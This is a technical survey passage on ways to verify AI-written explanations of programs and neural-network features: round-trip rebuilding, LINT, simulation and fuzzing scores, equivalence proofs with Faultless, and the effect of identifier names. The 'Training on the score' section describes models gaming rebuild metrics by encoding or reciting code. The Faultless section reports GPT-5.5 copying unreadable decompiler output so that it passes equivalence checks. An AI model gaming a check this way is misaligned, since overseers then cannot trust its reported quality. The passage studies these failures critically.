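Some of this knowledge is easy to subtract. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, developed a similar check for comparing models. A model describes a piece of code from a larger file. They then replace that piece with a comment containing the description, and the same model has to fill the gap. The rebuild counts as correct if the file passes all its tests. They take three descriptions with one rebuild each and average the results:

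```
RTC(x)  = average of sim(x̂, x), with x̂ rebuilt from a description of x
lift(x) = RTC(x) − average of sim(x̂, x), with x̂ rebuilt from "TODO: Implement."
```

Here x is the original code, x̂ is the rebuilt code, and sim is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. RTC stands for round-trip correctness. The lift is the part of RTC that the description adds, since the comment "TODO: Implement." contains no information about the code.

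On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, Gemini Nano 2 had a round-trip correctness of 18.9% but a lift of only 3.7 percentage points, so it would have rebuilt about 15% of the exercises correctly with no description. DeepSeekCoder-33B, the best model in the comparison, reached 40.2% with a lift of 30.4 points. The descriptions very slightly lowered the score of the weakest model, PaLM 2-S. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that the rebuilder can already infer a lot from function names such as `is_palindrome`. On code from real projects, where guessing is harder, the lift was higher, at 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro.

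All of these models are now old. But the lift takes little effort to measure, and it matters more as models improve, because a better rebuilder can guess more of the program.

Lift does not solve the problem with the primes, however. Without an explanation, no rebuilder would have guessed that it should print 100 prime numbers. The rebuilder needed the explanation to recognize the task but supplied the rest from memory, so measuring lift would attribute the whole result to the explanation. A better test would be to make a small, arbitrary change to the program, such as skipping primes that end in 7, and get a new explanation. If the rebuilt program still prints the ordinary list, either the explainer missed the change or the rebuilder ignored it, and reading the explanation shows which.

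*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) includes a theorem that seems to rule out such problems, but only when there is a deterministic equivalence between descriptions and code. The paper's method chooses good training examples partly by turning code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, into a description and back. According to the theorem, if this round trip is certain to preserve the code's meaning, then both steps preserve it too. Everyday explanations rarely have the required equivalence. For example, an incomplete name like `count_strings` fits several functions.

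Rebuilders also make their own mistakes. One of the game programs contains `u.harvest(2)`, which sends up to two workers to collect resources. GPT-4 misread this slightly and wrote that each unit collects at most two resources. In the best of its five attempts, the rebuilder ignored the number two and wrote `u.harvest(10)`.

Such losses persist in newer models. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests whether models can work out a program's output and then recover the input from it. The models lost information and invented details, and prompting techniques, extra training and having the models review their own answers did not fully fix this. The test does not ask models to explain the code, so it is weak evidence of how well they describe it, but it does suggest that the explainer may not be at fault every time a rebuild fails.

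Allamanis and colleagues use the same model to describe the code and to rebuild it, partly because a model that writes confusing descriptions would make a second model look bad at programming. Using different models may be better for judging explanations, because two copies of one model could share a misunderstanding or an odd way of phrasing things. An explanation is more convincing if several different models can rebuild the program from it.

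They also limit descriptions to 128 characters, so a description can dictate only very short code. A length limit is much easier to enforce than a ban on jargon, and it needs no verifier. 128 characters would be too few to explain a long program well, but a limit that grows with the size of the program could work for LINT too.

### Behaviour that the tests miss

A rebuild check can only compare the behaviour that someone tests. Allamanis and colleagues took code from open-source Python projects with working test suites, and considered only pieces that the tests run. When they deleted these pieces one at a time, about 40% of the deletions did not change the test results. For that code, even an empty description and an empty rebuild would have passed. They removed these pieces, which left 5,961 from 58 projects. Anyone who uses a rebuild check can do the same by deleting the function, running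 the tests, and ignoring the score if nothing fails.

The remaining tests can still miss rare cases. The plain factorial program in the LINT experiment stores its result in an ordinary C integer, which on most computers can't go above about 2.1 billion, so the program works up to 12 and gives wrong answers from 13 onwards. The explanation doesn't mention this limit, which is probably the most useful fact for someone about to use the program. The rebuilder chose a larger type of integer, which works up to 20, so tests with small numbers would show no difference between the two programs.

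The game programs have a similar gap, because Bashir and colleagues compared actions only in situations that the original program reached in matches against ten opponents on one map. An order that matters only against some unusual strategy might never come up in those matches.

*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) proposes a rebuild check for entire codebases. A model describes every part of the code by filling in a fixed form with six fields, and the check regenerates code from these descriptions. It requires the tests passed by one version to include all those passed by the other, rather than exact equivalence. This is a sensible compromise for software that people maintain, since exact equivalence is rarely possible to prove. But programmers write most tests for cases they have thought of, and a synthesized or evolved program may do something odd in other cases. For such programs,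 it would make sense to add random inputs and extreme ones like 0, negative numbers and empty lists.

### Whether people agree with the score

Even a perfect rebuild only shows that a model could follow the explanation. To test how well LINT predicts what people can follow, Bashir and colleagues recruited 93 participants through two computing departments. Sixty looked at MicroRTS programs and 33 at programs for Karel, a simulated robot that people use to learn programming. They rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5, then chose which of several videos showed what the program does.

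| Karel program | LINT score | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |

LINT separates the two programs that people found easy from the three they found harder, but it does little more than that. It scores Seeder as almost completely unreadable, yet people recognized Seeder's behaviour nearly as often as Maze's. Bashir and colleagues reply that some participants could easily rule out the wrong videos for Seeder, which is plausible. TopOff has the highest LINT score of the three hard programs, but people understood it worst.

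The correlation between LINT and the ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with the video answers was only 0.204 for Karel and 0.126 for MicroRTS. All four correlations are statistically significant, but they come from five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs (two originals and their obfuscated versions), so choosing a few different programs could have changed them a lot. For one of the two MicroRTS pairs, LINT fell only from 0.754 to 0.712 with obfuscation, a drop within the margin of error, while the average rating fell from 3.90 to 3.40.

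Bashir and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking GPT-4 to score how interpretable the programs were, which did worse. Its scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.02 for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS. Having a model use an explanation seems more informative than asking for its opinion.

They generally explain these discrepancies by saying that LINT works when programs differ greatly in readability, and that people's rankings may be unstable when the differences are small. They repeat their concern that the model may have more knowledge than the reader, and add that it may reason for a different amount of time. Conversely, if the model lacks knowledge of a language, a program in that language could get a low score even though people who know the language can read it easily. In the first paper, they call user studies the "gold standard" and present LINT as a cheap tool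 to use during development.

This mismatch is likely to get worse. A model from 2026 could probably explain and rebuild many programs that GPT-4 could not, so those programs would get higher LINT scores without being any easier for a person to read.

### Training on the score

Bashir and colleagues advise against using LINT as a target, whether for training an explainer or for guiding a program synthesizer's search, because the system could learn to disregard the constraints and pass on the program in a form that only the rebuilder can use. Allamanis and colleagues give the same warning about round-trip correctness, since a model could ignore the request for a description and recite the code, which the rebuilder would then copy. They consider this unlikely in a normally trained model, but write that it could arise naturally in one trained on the score.

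*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training of this kind for chemistry models. The reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the original input, given its own output, because rebuilding the input at every training step would take too much computing. A second reward, for using the right format, has enough weight that an output in the wrong format, however well it preserves the input, can never earn more than one in the right format. According to the paper, this easily prevents the model from copying its input.

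The same fix would be harder to apply to explanations. Software can check that an output follows a fixed format, but an explanation that dictates the program in plain English would pass a format check too. The closest equivalent is the verifier in LINT, which rejected an explanation containing a usable formula but accepted the one about containers. Training would reward an explainer for finding more of these verifier mistakes, and readers could not tell from the rebuild score alone that it had found them.

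## Checking an explanation by prediction, proof and substitution

A rebuild score depends partly on what the rebuilder knows and gets wrong, but other checks don't need a rebuilder. A person or a model can use the explanation to predict what the artifact will do on new inputs. If the explanation is itself readable code, software can try to prove that it behaves like the original, or someone can put it in the original's place and see what stops working. The easiest check is to ask another language model whether the explanation looks right, but this gives the weakest evidence.

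### Predicting new outputs

A prediction check needs an artifact that runs, inputs that the explainer has not seen, and someone to make the predictions. This is easy for an ordinary program. Someone who knows only that the bin-packing heuristic leaves at most 7 units free, or otherwise more than 21, can predict whether it will prefer a bin with 5 units left over to one with 15, then run it to check. The check should use inputs for which plausible explanations predict different outputs, which is why [1, 1, 1] was a bad test for the counting function.

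Researchers use this check most for neural networks. A neuron in a language model outputs a number, its activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 the texts on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL was most active and asked what the neuron responds to. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, read only this explanation and predicted the neuron's activation for each token of some test texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones p:

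```
r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √( Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)² )
```

A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. One of the neurons in GPT-2 XL responds to "stop" after "don't". With made-up activations for two short texts, "don't stop now" and "the bus stop", two possible explanations would score as follows:

| | don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop | Score |
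|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |

The first explanation gets the maximum score of 1 even though the simulator predicted 8 instead of 10, because correlation does not depend on scale. The second scores 0.63, which is 66.7 divided by the square root of 83.3 × 133.3.

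In practice the second explanation would probably score much higher. Most neurons are rarely active, so researchers usually test on a mix of random texts and texts that activate the neuron strongly. Suppose there are five of each, all ten tokens long, and each strongly activating text contains "don't stop" once. If "stop" never occurs in the random texts, the overly broad explanation scores 1.0. If it occurs once, as in "bus stop", the score is still 0.91. In a large sample of ordinary text where only one "stop" in five follows "don't", the score would be about 0.45. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes this point with the same word in a blog post about scoring methods.

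Testing mainly on strong activations also hides what a neuron does the rest of the time. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread quite evenly over all inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) still recommends correlation, because correlation penalizes both missed activations and false alarms and needs no cut-off for what counts as active. The choice of test texts is therefore a bigger problem than the correlation formula.

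But the formula is a bad choice for ordinary programs. On [4], [4, 6] and [5, 3, 7], the counting function returns 1, 2 and 3. Someone who thinks it adds up the list would predict 4, 10 and 15. Those predictions are all wrong, yet their correlation with the real outputs is 0.999. Predictions about programs should have to match the real outputs exactly.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 study, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neuron explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The procedure also took a lot of computing because the simulator had to make a prediction for every token.

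### Cheaper predictions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly explain features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. There can be millions of features, which makes simulation impractical. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a good explanation should mainly distinguish texts where a feature is active from texts where it is not. They developed several tests that use yes-or-no questions of this kind and take less compute. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, are among the four methods that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

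| Method | What the scoring model does with the explanation |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation for every token |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the right ones |
| Purity | Rates from 0 to 2 how well each text fits, to test whether only fitting texts activate the feature strongly |

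Fuzzing and detection reveal different mistakes. The explanation "the word 'stop'" could do well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens are that word, but still fail on detection when a text contains "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods.

An explanation's score can depend heavily on the sample of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time and measured how reliably the same features kept their scores. A reliability of 1 means all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, and a value around 0 means practically none of it does. The table gives the results for a small language model, Pythia-160M, and then for a larger one, Apertus-8B.

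| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

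A feature's simulation score on one random set of texts barely predicts its score on the next. The score also depends on the source of the texts, although some of that variation may be genuine, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia articles. Averages over many features were much more stable. Anyone judging a single explanation should score it on several samples.

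It can also be possible to score well without reading the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Neuronpedia had cropped the texts around the strongest activation, so the middle token was nearly always a correct one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and the rule's advantage is no longer clear if the marks in the "no" cases are placed at random. However, a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, reached 96.9%.

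The data from 2023 have a similar weakness. The file for each neuron lists the five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not exploit the order because it did not know it, and Chen found little evidence that the fuzzing models relied on the middle token either. But a simulation score of 0.2 is weak evidence for an explanation when this rule scores higher without using the explanation at all.

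Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score and repeating the test with the explanations shuffled, so that each feature gets another feature's explanation. On new texts without the position clue, a commercial scoring model, Jev, reached 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the features, though most of the behaviour remains unexplained.

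### Proving that two functions are equivalent

Correct predictions support an explanation only for the inputs that someone tried. A proof covers all possible inputs, but it needs an explanation written formally, for example as readable code. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) presents a tool that attempts such proofs for decompiled C functions.

A deterministic decompiler translates machine code by fixed rules. Its output is hard to read, with names like `func5` and `a1`, but fairly dependable. A neural decompiler is a language model whose output is closer to what a programmer would have written but can contain mistakes. Faultless compares the two outputs.

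Faultless uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of actual values. Suppose the deterministic decompiler produces `return a1 + 4*a1;` and the model writes `return count * 5;`. Faultless gives both functions the same unknown input n and obtains n + 4n and 5n. It then uses Z3, a program for solving logical formulas, to check whether any n makes these different. None does, so the functions are equivalent. When the code branches, Faultless follows both branches and merges the results into one expression of the form "if n > 0, then this, otherwise that".

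Loops need another approach because nobody knows in advance how often they will run. For a loop that starts a counter at 0 and adds 1 on each pass, Faultless uses a symbol, c, for the counter's value at the start of any pass. If both versions start the counter at 0, change c to c + 1 and continue under the same conditions, they agree after every pass. This works only if each loop in one version corresponds to a loop in the other, which may not hold because compilers sometimes restructure loops to make them faster.

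No tool can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Faultless therefore returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and the second result doesn't mean that the functions differ.

Decompiled code makes the problem harder, because an analyst often picks one function out of a large program without having the functions it calls, the code that calls it or the definitions of global variables. The function won't compile on its own, so ordinary tests are impossible. In one of the examples, the original source looks up an item in a table:

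```
int index = hash_find_index(h, item);
if (index == -1)
    return ((void *)0);
void *out = gap_get(h->data, index);
return out;
```

The deterministic decompiler calls the two functions `func4` and `func1`, and GPT-5.5 invented its own names. Faultless cannot inspect the code of these functions. It treats two calls as the same if they receive the same inputs under the same conditions, and it checks that the names can be paired consistently. GPT-5.5's first version read the item directly with `table->entries[index]` instead of calling a function. Faultless reported the missing call, and GPT-5.5 added it. The mistake mattered because the direct read skipped additional checks that `gap_get` performs.

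Missing context also leads Faultless to accept some code as equivalent when it isn't. It ignores the order of calls, so it treats printing "a" and then "b" as equivalent to printing "b" and then "a". It would presumably also accept a function that closes a file before writing to it as equivalent to one that writes first.

Dramko and colleagues first measured how often Faultless can prove a true equivalence, using original C functions and their deterministically decompiled versions. For code compiled without optimization, it proved 805 of 1,565 pairs equivalent (51.4%), failed on 495 and crashed on 265. With optimization, it proved 43% to 45%. An earlier tool, codealign, proved 4% to 7%. The researchers had already removed the roughly 30% of functions with features that Faultless does not support, so it could prove just over a third of all the unoptimized functions. Faultless took less than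 a second for 90.1% of the functions.

In a second experiment, they compared Faultless with unit tests on functions that a neural decompiler had written. Leaving out crashes, the results were:

| | Faultless: equivalent | Faultless: unable to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 525 | 81 |
| Failed the tests | 6 | 70 |

Faultless and the tests agreed in 87.2% of cases. Its "equivalent" verdicts were almost always right, but most of the functions in this set were correct anyway. It accepted five of the 75 or so incorrect functions, or about 7%, and that rate matters more to someone who relies on it to catch mistakes. A sixth apparent error was a fault in the test. Four of the five real errors involved changes to memory inside a loop. For instance, Faultless will accept that setting every value in a linked list to 0 is equivalent to setting every value to 1. Dramko and colleagues regard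 such errors as gaps in the current software that they could fix.

Faultless could not prove some functions, but more than half of these had passed the tests, so a failed proof is weak evidence of a mistake.

Dramko and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 decompile functions. When Faultless could not prove the result equivalent to the deterministic version, they gave its feedback to GPT-5.5, up to three times. The table shows how often Faultless could prove the result equivalent to each version, again excluding crashes.

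| | Deterministic version | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized code | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| With feedback | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Optimized code, with a request to keep the loops | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| With feedback | 92.4% | 48.0% |

The matches with the original source hardly changed, though they should have risen too if the feedback had mainly corrected real mistakes. A copy of the artifact passes any equivalence check without explaining anything, and GPT-5.5 often responded to the feedback by copying the deterministic version more closely, for example by turning `root->left` back into `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`. In extreme cases, it returned almost the same unreadable code.

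A proof doesn't check names or comments either. Faultless would still accept the lookup function if it were named `delete_expired_entries`. It also compares the model's code only with the deterministic decompiler's output, so code that repeats a decompiler error will pass. Of 30 failed proofs sampled from the first experiment, four failed because the decompiler had got the function wrong.

### Replacing part of the artifact

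Substitution means running the explanation in place of the thing it explains, as NomNom does with its rebuilt functions. It requires access to the artifact's internals and an explanation that produces actual values. For neural networks, it can also reveal differences in function that prediction misses. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences, and the explanation "active on full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

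Bills and colleagues had a substitution score too. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, the network runs with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations, and then again with the neuron fixed at its average:

```
score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations)
            / (change in output with the average activation)
```

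A score of 1 means the network's output stays the same, and 0 means the explanation does no better than a constant. Because computing this score takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Huang, Geiger and colleagues later tested the same explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found that even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the network handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

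Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, apply substitution to attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. For each token, a head produces a row of weights that add up to 1. A program that explains the head takes a sentence and produces the same rows. If every token draws only on the first one, the program only needs to put a 1 at the start of each row.

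Researchers recorded the attention weights on simple children's stories and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the largest ones for each head. Claude wrote a Python function, saw where the function did best and worst, and revised it once. This produced one function for each of 1,664 heads in four models (BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B) and cost about $150 in total, or 9 cents per head.

A program's score measures how much its weights overlap with the real ones. It is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one, a program that puts all its weight on the first token scores 0.7 / (1.0 + 0.3), or about 0.54.

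When Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the collection on every head, they found that for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for some other head fitted better than the one Claude wrote for that head. In TinyLlama, the average overlap was 0.28 for the program meant for the head and 0.67 for the best one. (These figures are from the appendix. The main text gives higher averages for the best programs, at 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B.) Much of the success therefore came from searching a large collection rather than from Claude understanding each head. Hayes and colleagues do not set a threshold for a match, but they report that a substantial fraction of heads stay below 0.6.

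They then replaced heads with the programs that fit them best, starting with the closest fits. The programs supplied only the attention weights, and the network still computed what each head does with the tokens it draws on. When a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B (about 380 of 1,520) were replaced, the average increase in perplexity was "as low as" 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a 16% increase is like going from 10 equally likely options to between 11 and 12. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

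Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of those heads, but their own comparison with removing the heads makes this doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, removing heads did about as much harm as replacing them, until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Even a wrong program will pass a substitution test if the network barely needs the part it replaces. Each set also had only 200 questions, which makes a loss of a few percentage points hard to detect.

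The perplexity results are stronger evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with the programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the programs did no better than deletion until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. This shows the programs are not interchangeable, but deletion is the fairer comparison because a wrong program can do more harm than no program. The test texts were of the same kind as those Claude had worked from.

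Intervention scoring, another method from Paulo and colleagues, does not need a replacement program. It changes a feature's activation and tests whether the resulting text raises the probability that a language model assigns to the explanation. One feature makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. For such a feature, it is easier to write and check an explanation of what it causes than an explanation of when it is active.

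### Asking another model for a grade

A language model can grade an explanation in a single request, without running the artifact. But GPT-4's direct readability ratings were almost unrelated to people's ratings in the study by Bashir and colleagues, and LINT's verifier accepted the explanation about containers.

Models do better on narrow questions with a known answer. In fuzzing, a model grades an explanation by judging whether it fits one marked example at a time. The 83.8% accuracy in Chen's data is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and some of the errors must come from bad explanations rather than bad grading.

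It is less clear how well such grades agree with stricter checks. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with simulation more closely than their other methods did, and Bills and colleagues found that simulation roughly tracked substitution. But the explanations that scored best in simulation did badly in Huang and colleagues' causal tests. None of these studies compared a model's grades for whole explanations of programs with proofs, so it would be unwise to assume that the two agree.

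Comparing an explanation with a reference text is a poor substitute for testing it. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations of the same feature were very similar by two standard measures of textual similarity, even when their scores varied a lot.

A second model is better used to look for counterexamples than to grade the explanation. Running the code or network on a suggested counterexample shows whether it is real, even if the model's own judgement is unreliable. OpenAI raised its simulation scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanations in light of the neuron's real activations.

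### Choosing a check

The right check depends on whether the artifact can run, what form the explanation takes and what someone wants to do with it.

| Artifact and purpose | Most suitable check | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized function that needs documentation | Exact predictions on new inputs | Include empty lists, negative numbers and cases where rival explanations differ |
| Evolved formula or heuristic that people want to learn from | Predictions by people | Use readers with the same background as the intended audience |
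| Decompiled function that cannot run on its own | Proof against the deterministic version | Check the names separately, and reject near-copies |
| Readable program meant to replace the original | Proof, then both programs side by side in use | Keep the original for cases that neither check covers |
| Thousands of network features that need searchable labels | Detection | Use several samples of text and shuffled explanations |
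| Part of a network that someone wants to change | Substitution or intervention | Compare the result with deleting the part |
| Draft explanation that may contain jargon | Grade from another model | Do not treat the grade as evidence that the explanation is true |

If the artifact runs, it usually makes sense to start by testing a few predictions, because one wrong prediction can expose a bad explanation within seconds. Proof and substitution take more preparation and are most worthwhile when someone will rely on the explanation in untested situations.

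## How names in the code change the explanation

Names affect what a language model writes about a program but not what the program does, so Faultless can prove two functions equivalent whatever their names are. Machine-made code often has no useful names, and any that a decompiler or another model has already guessed may be wrong.

### One function, four sets of names

The four versions of the function below all count the deliveries that took longer than promised. The first has informative names, the second has placeholders, the third has names that suggest a different purpose, and the fourth has names a model might propose after seeing only the second version.

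```
# Informative names
def count_late(delivery_days, promised):
    late = 0
    for days in delivery_days:
        if days > promised:
            late += 1
    return late

# Meaningless names
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v1:
        if v4 > v2:
            v3 += 1
    return v3

# Misleading names
def total_cost(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > discount:
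            total += 1
    return total

# Restored names
def count_above(values, threshold):
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > threshold:
            count += 1
    return count
```

All four return 2 for the list [2, 5, 9] and the number 4.

A reader of the first version learns that the function counts delivery times above a limit. Only the counting is visible in the code itself, so `count_above` is about the most a careful model can recover from the second version. `count_hot_days(temperatures, limit)` would fit the code equally well, and no test of the function could show that the name is wrong.

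A programmer chose names for compiled or obfuscated code when writing the source, even if nobody can recover them now, but synthesized and evolved programs never had any. Unless the specification explains what the numbers in such a program stand for, a name like `count_above`, which describes only the operation, is probably the best available.

### What summaries lose without names

Early code models depended heavily on names. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GraphCodeBERT, a small model from 2021, by giving it an English description and asking it to find the matching function among 999 others. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function, so always ranking it first would give 100%. On Java code, the model scored 70%. Replacing variable names with random strings lowered this to 68%, and replacing the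 function's own name lowered it to 61%. Replacing the names of the functions it calls made almost no difference. But when all three kinds of name were missing, the score fell to 17%.

The separate losses add up to only 13 points, while the joint loss is 53. The model can apparently use one kind of name when another is missing, so even a few surviving names may help a lot. The loss was also much smaller on a task without English descriptions. When the model had to decide whether two Java functions do the same thing, its score fell from 95% to 87%.

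Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four larger models on two kinds of Python code. ClassEval contains classes (bundles of related functions and data) for everyday purposes, such as a Minesweeper game. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. The researchers renamed everything consistently without changing the code's structure, and checked that the programs still ran correctly. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The table shows the scores out of 100 before and after renaming.

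| What the model summarized | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Single method of a class | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Contest solution | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

(The text of the paper gives 80.2 instead of 78.2 for the last score.)

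With the original names in the code, GPT-4o recognized Minesweeper and described how to play and win it. Without them, it described updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, line by line, and never mentioned a game. Le and colleagues explain that names connect the operations in the code to ideas people already know. Without names, a model can still report the operations accurately, but its explanation lacks their purpose. The prompt also required a summary of the class and of every method, with no option to answer that the purpose was unclear, and describing the code line by line is a fairly safe way to meet that requirement.

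People seem to have similar trouble. According to *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found that obfuscation disrupts the cues programmers use to guess what a program is for and forces them to read more deliberately.

The contest solutions lost much less because their variable names were already short, with a median length of about two characters compared with about eight in ClassEval, and because the purpose is usually clear from the algorithm. One of the solutions turns a string into a palindrome, and its summary stayed practically the same after renaming. The summary mentions that the code changes characters symmetrically but omits that it always keeps the alphabetically earlier letter of each pair, which was the point of the exercise.

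GPT-4o both wrote summaries and scored them, which is a weakness of the study. This is unlikely to have caused the main result, since GPT-4o's own summaries lost the most points. A bigger concern is that the reference summaries describe the code's purpose, so an accurate account of grid updates gets a low score if it doesn't mention Minesweeper. The drop in scores probably reflects missing purposes more than false statements.

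### Why predicting the output gets harder too

Renaming shouldn't matter when a model only has to work out what a program returns, because every step of the calculation stays the same. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 classes and 96 contest solutions with many branches, using four kinds of replacement names. These are the percentages of correct first answers for the contest solutions:

| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
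|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

A model can use a familiar name as a shortcut. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), the model recognized the name of a Java method, `binomialCoefficient`, and calculated the answer from the textbook formula instead of following the code. The shortcut works only if the method does what its name suggests, and the `computeE` program in the LINT experiment does not.

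Le and colleagues suspect an even simpler shortcut, in which the names trigger recall of a program and its output from the model's training data. To test this, they created new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times.

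This is good evidence that some recitation happens, but recitation can't explain most of the losses. Misleading names nearly eliminated GPT-4o's recitation, yet its accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V3 never recited an old output on these programs but still lost 7.5 points with look-alike strings.

Look-alike strings lowered the models' performance the most on average, in both sets of programs. One likely reason is that the models mixed up the variables, though Le and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of the loss comes from confusing replacement names rather than from the absence of meaning. Numbered placeholders such as `var1` and `var2` are therefore a fairer way to remove names.

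### When removing names helps

Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, found that models' results could improve when the code had no meaningful names. They took about 73,500 methods from BigCloneEval, a dataset of labeled code from real Java projects, and asked models whether each one implements a particular algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. Only about 1,040 of the methods did. They then gave every identifier a random name and asked again.

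Precision is the share of the methods a model flags that implement the algorithm. Recall is the share of the real implementations that the model flags. F1 combines the two into one score, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

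(The text of the paper says that recall fell for all three models, but its own figures show a rise for Llama.)

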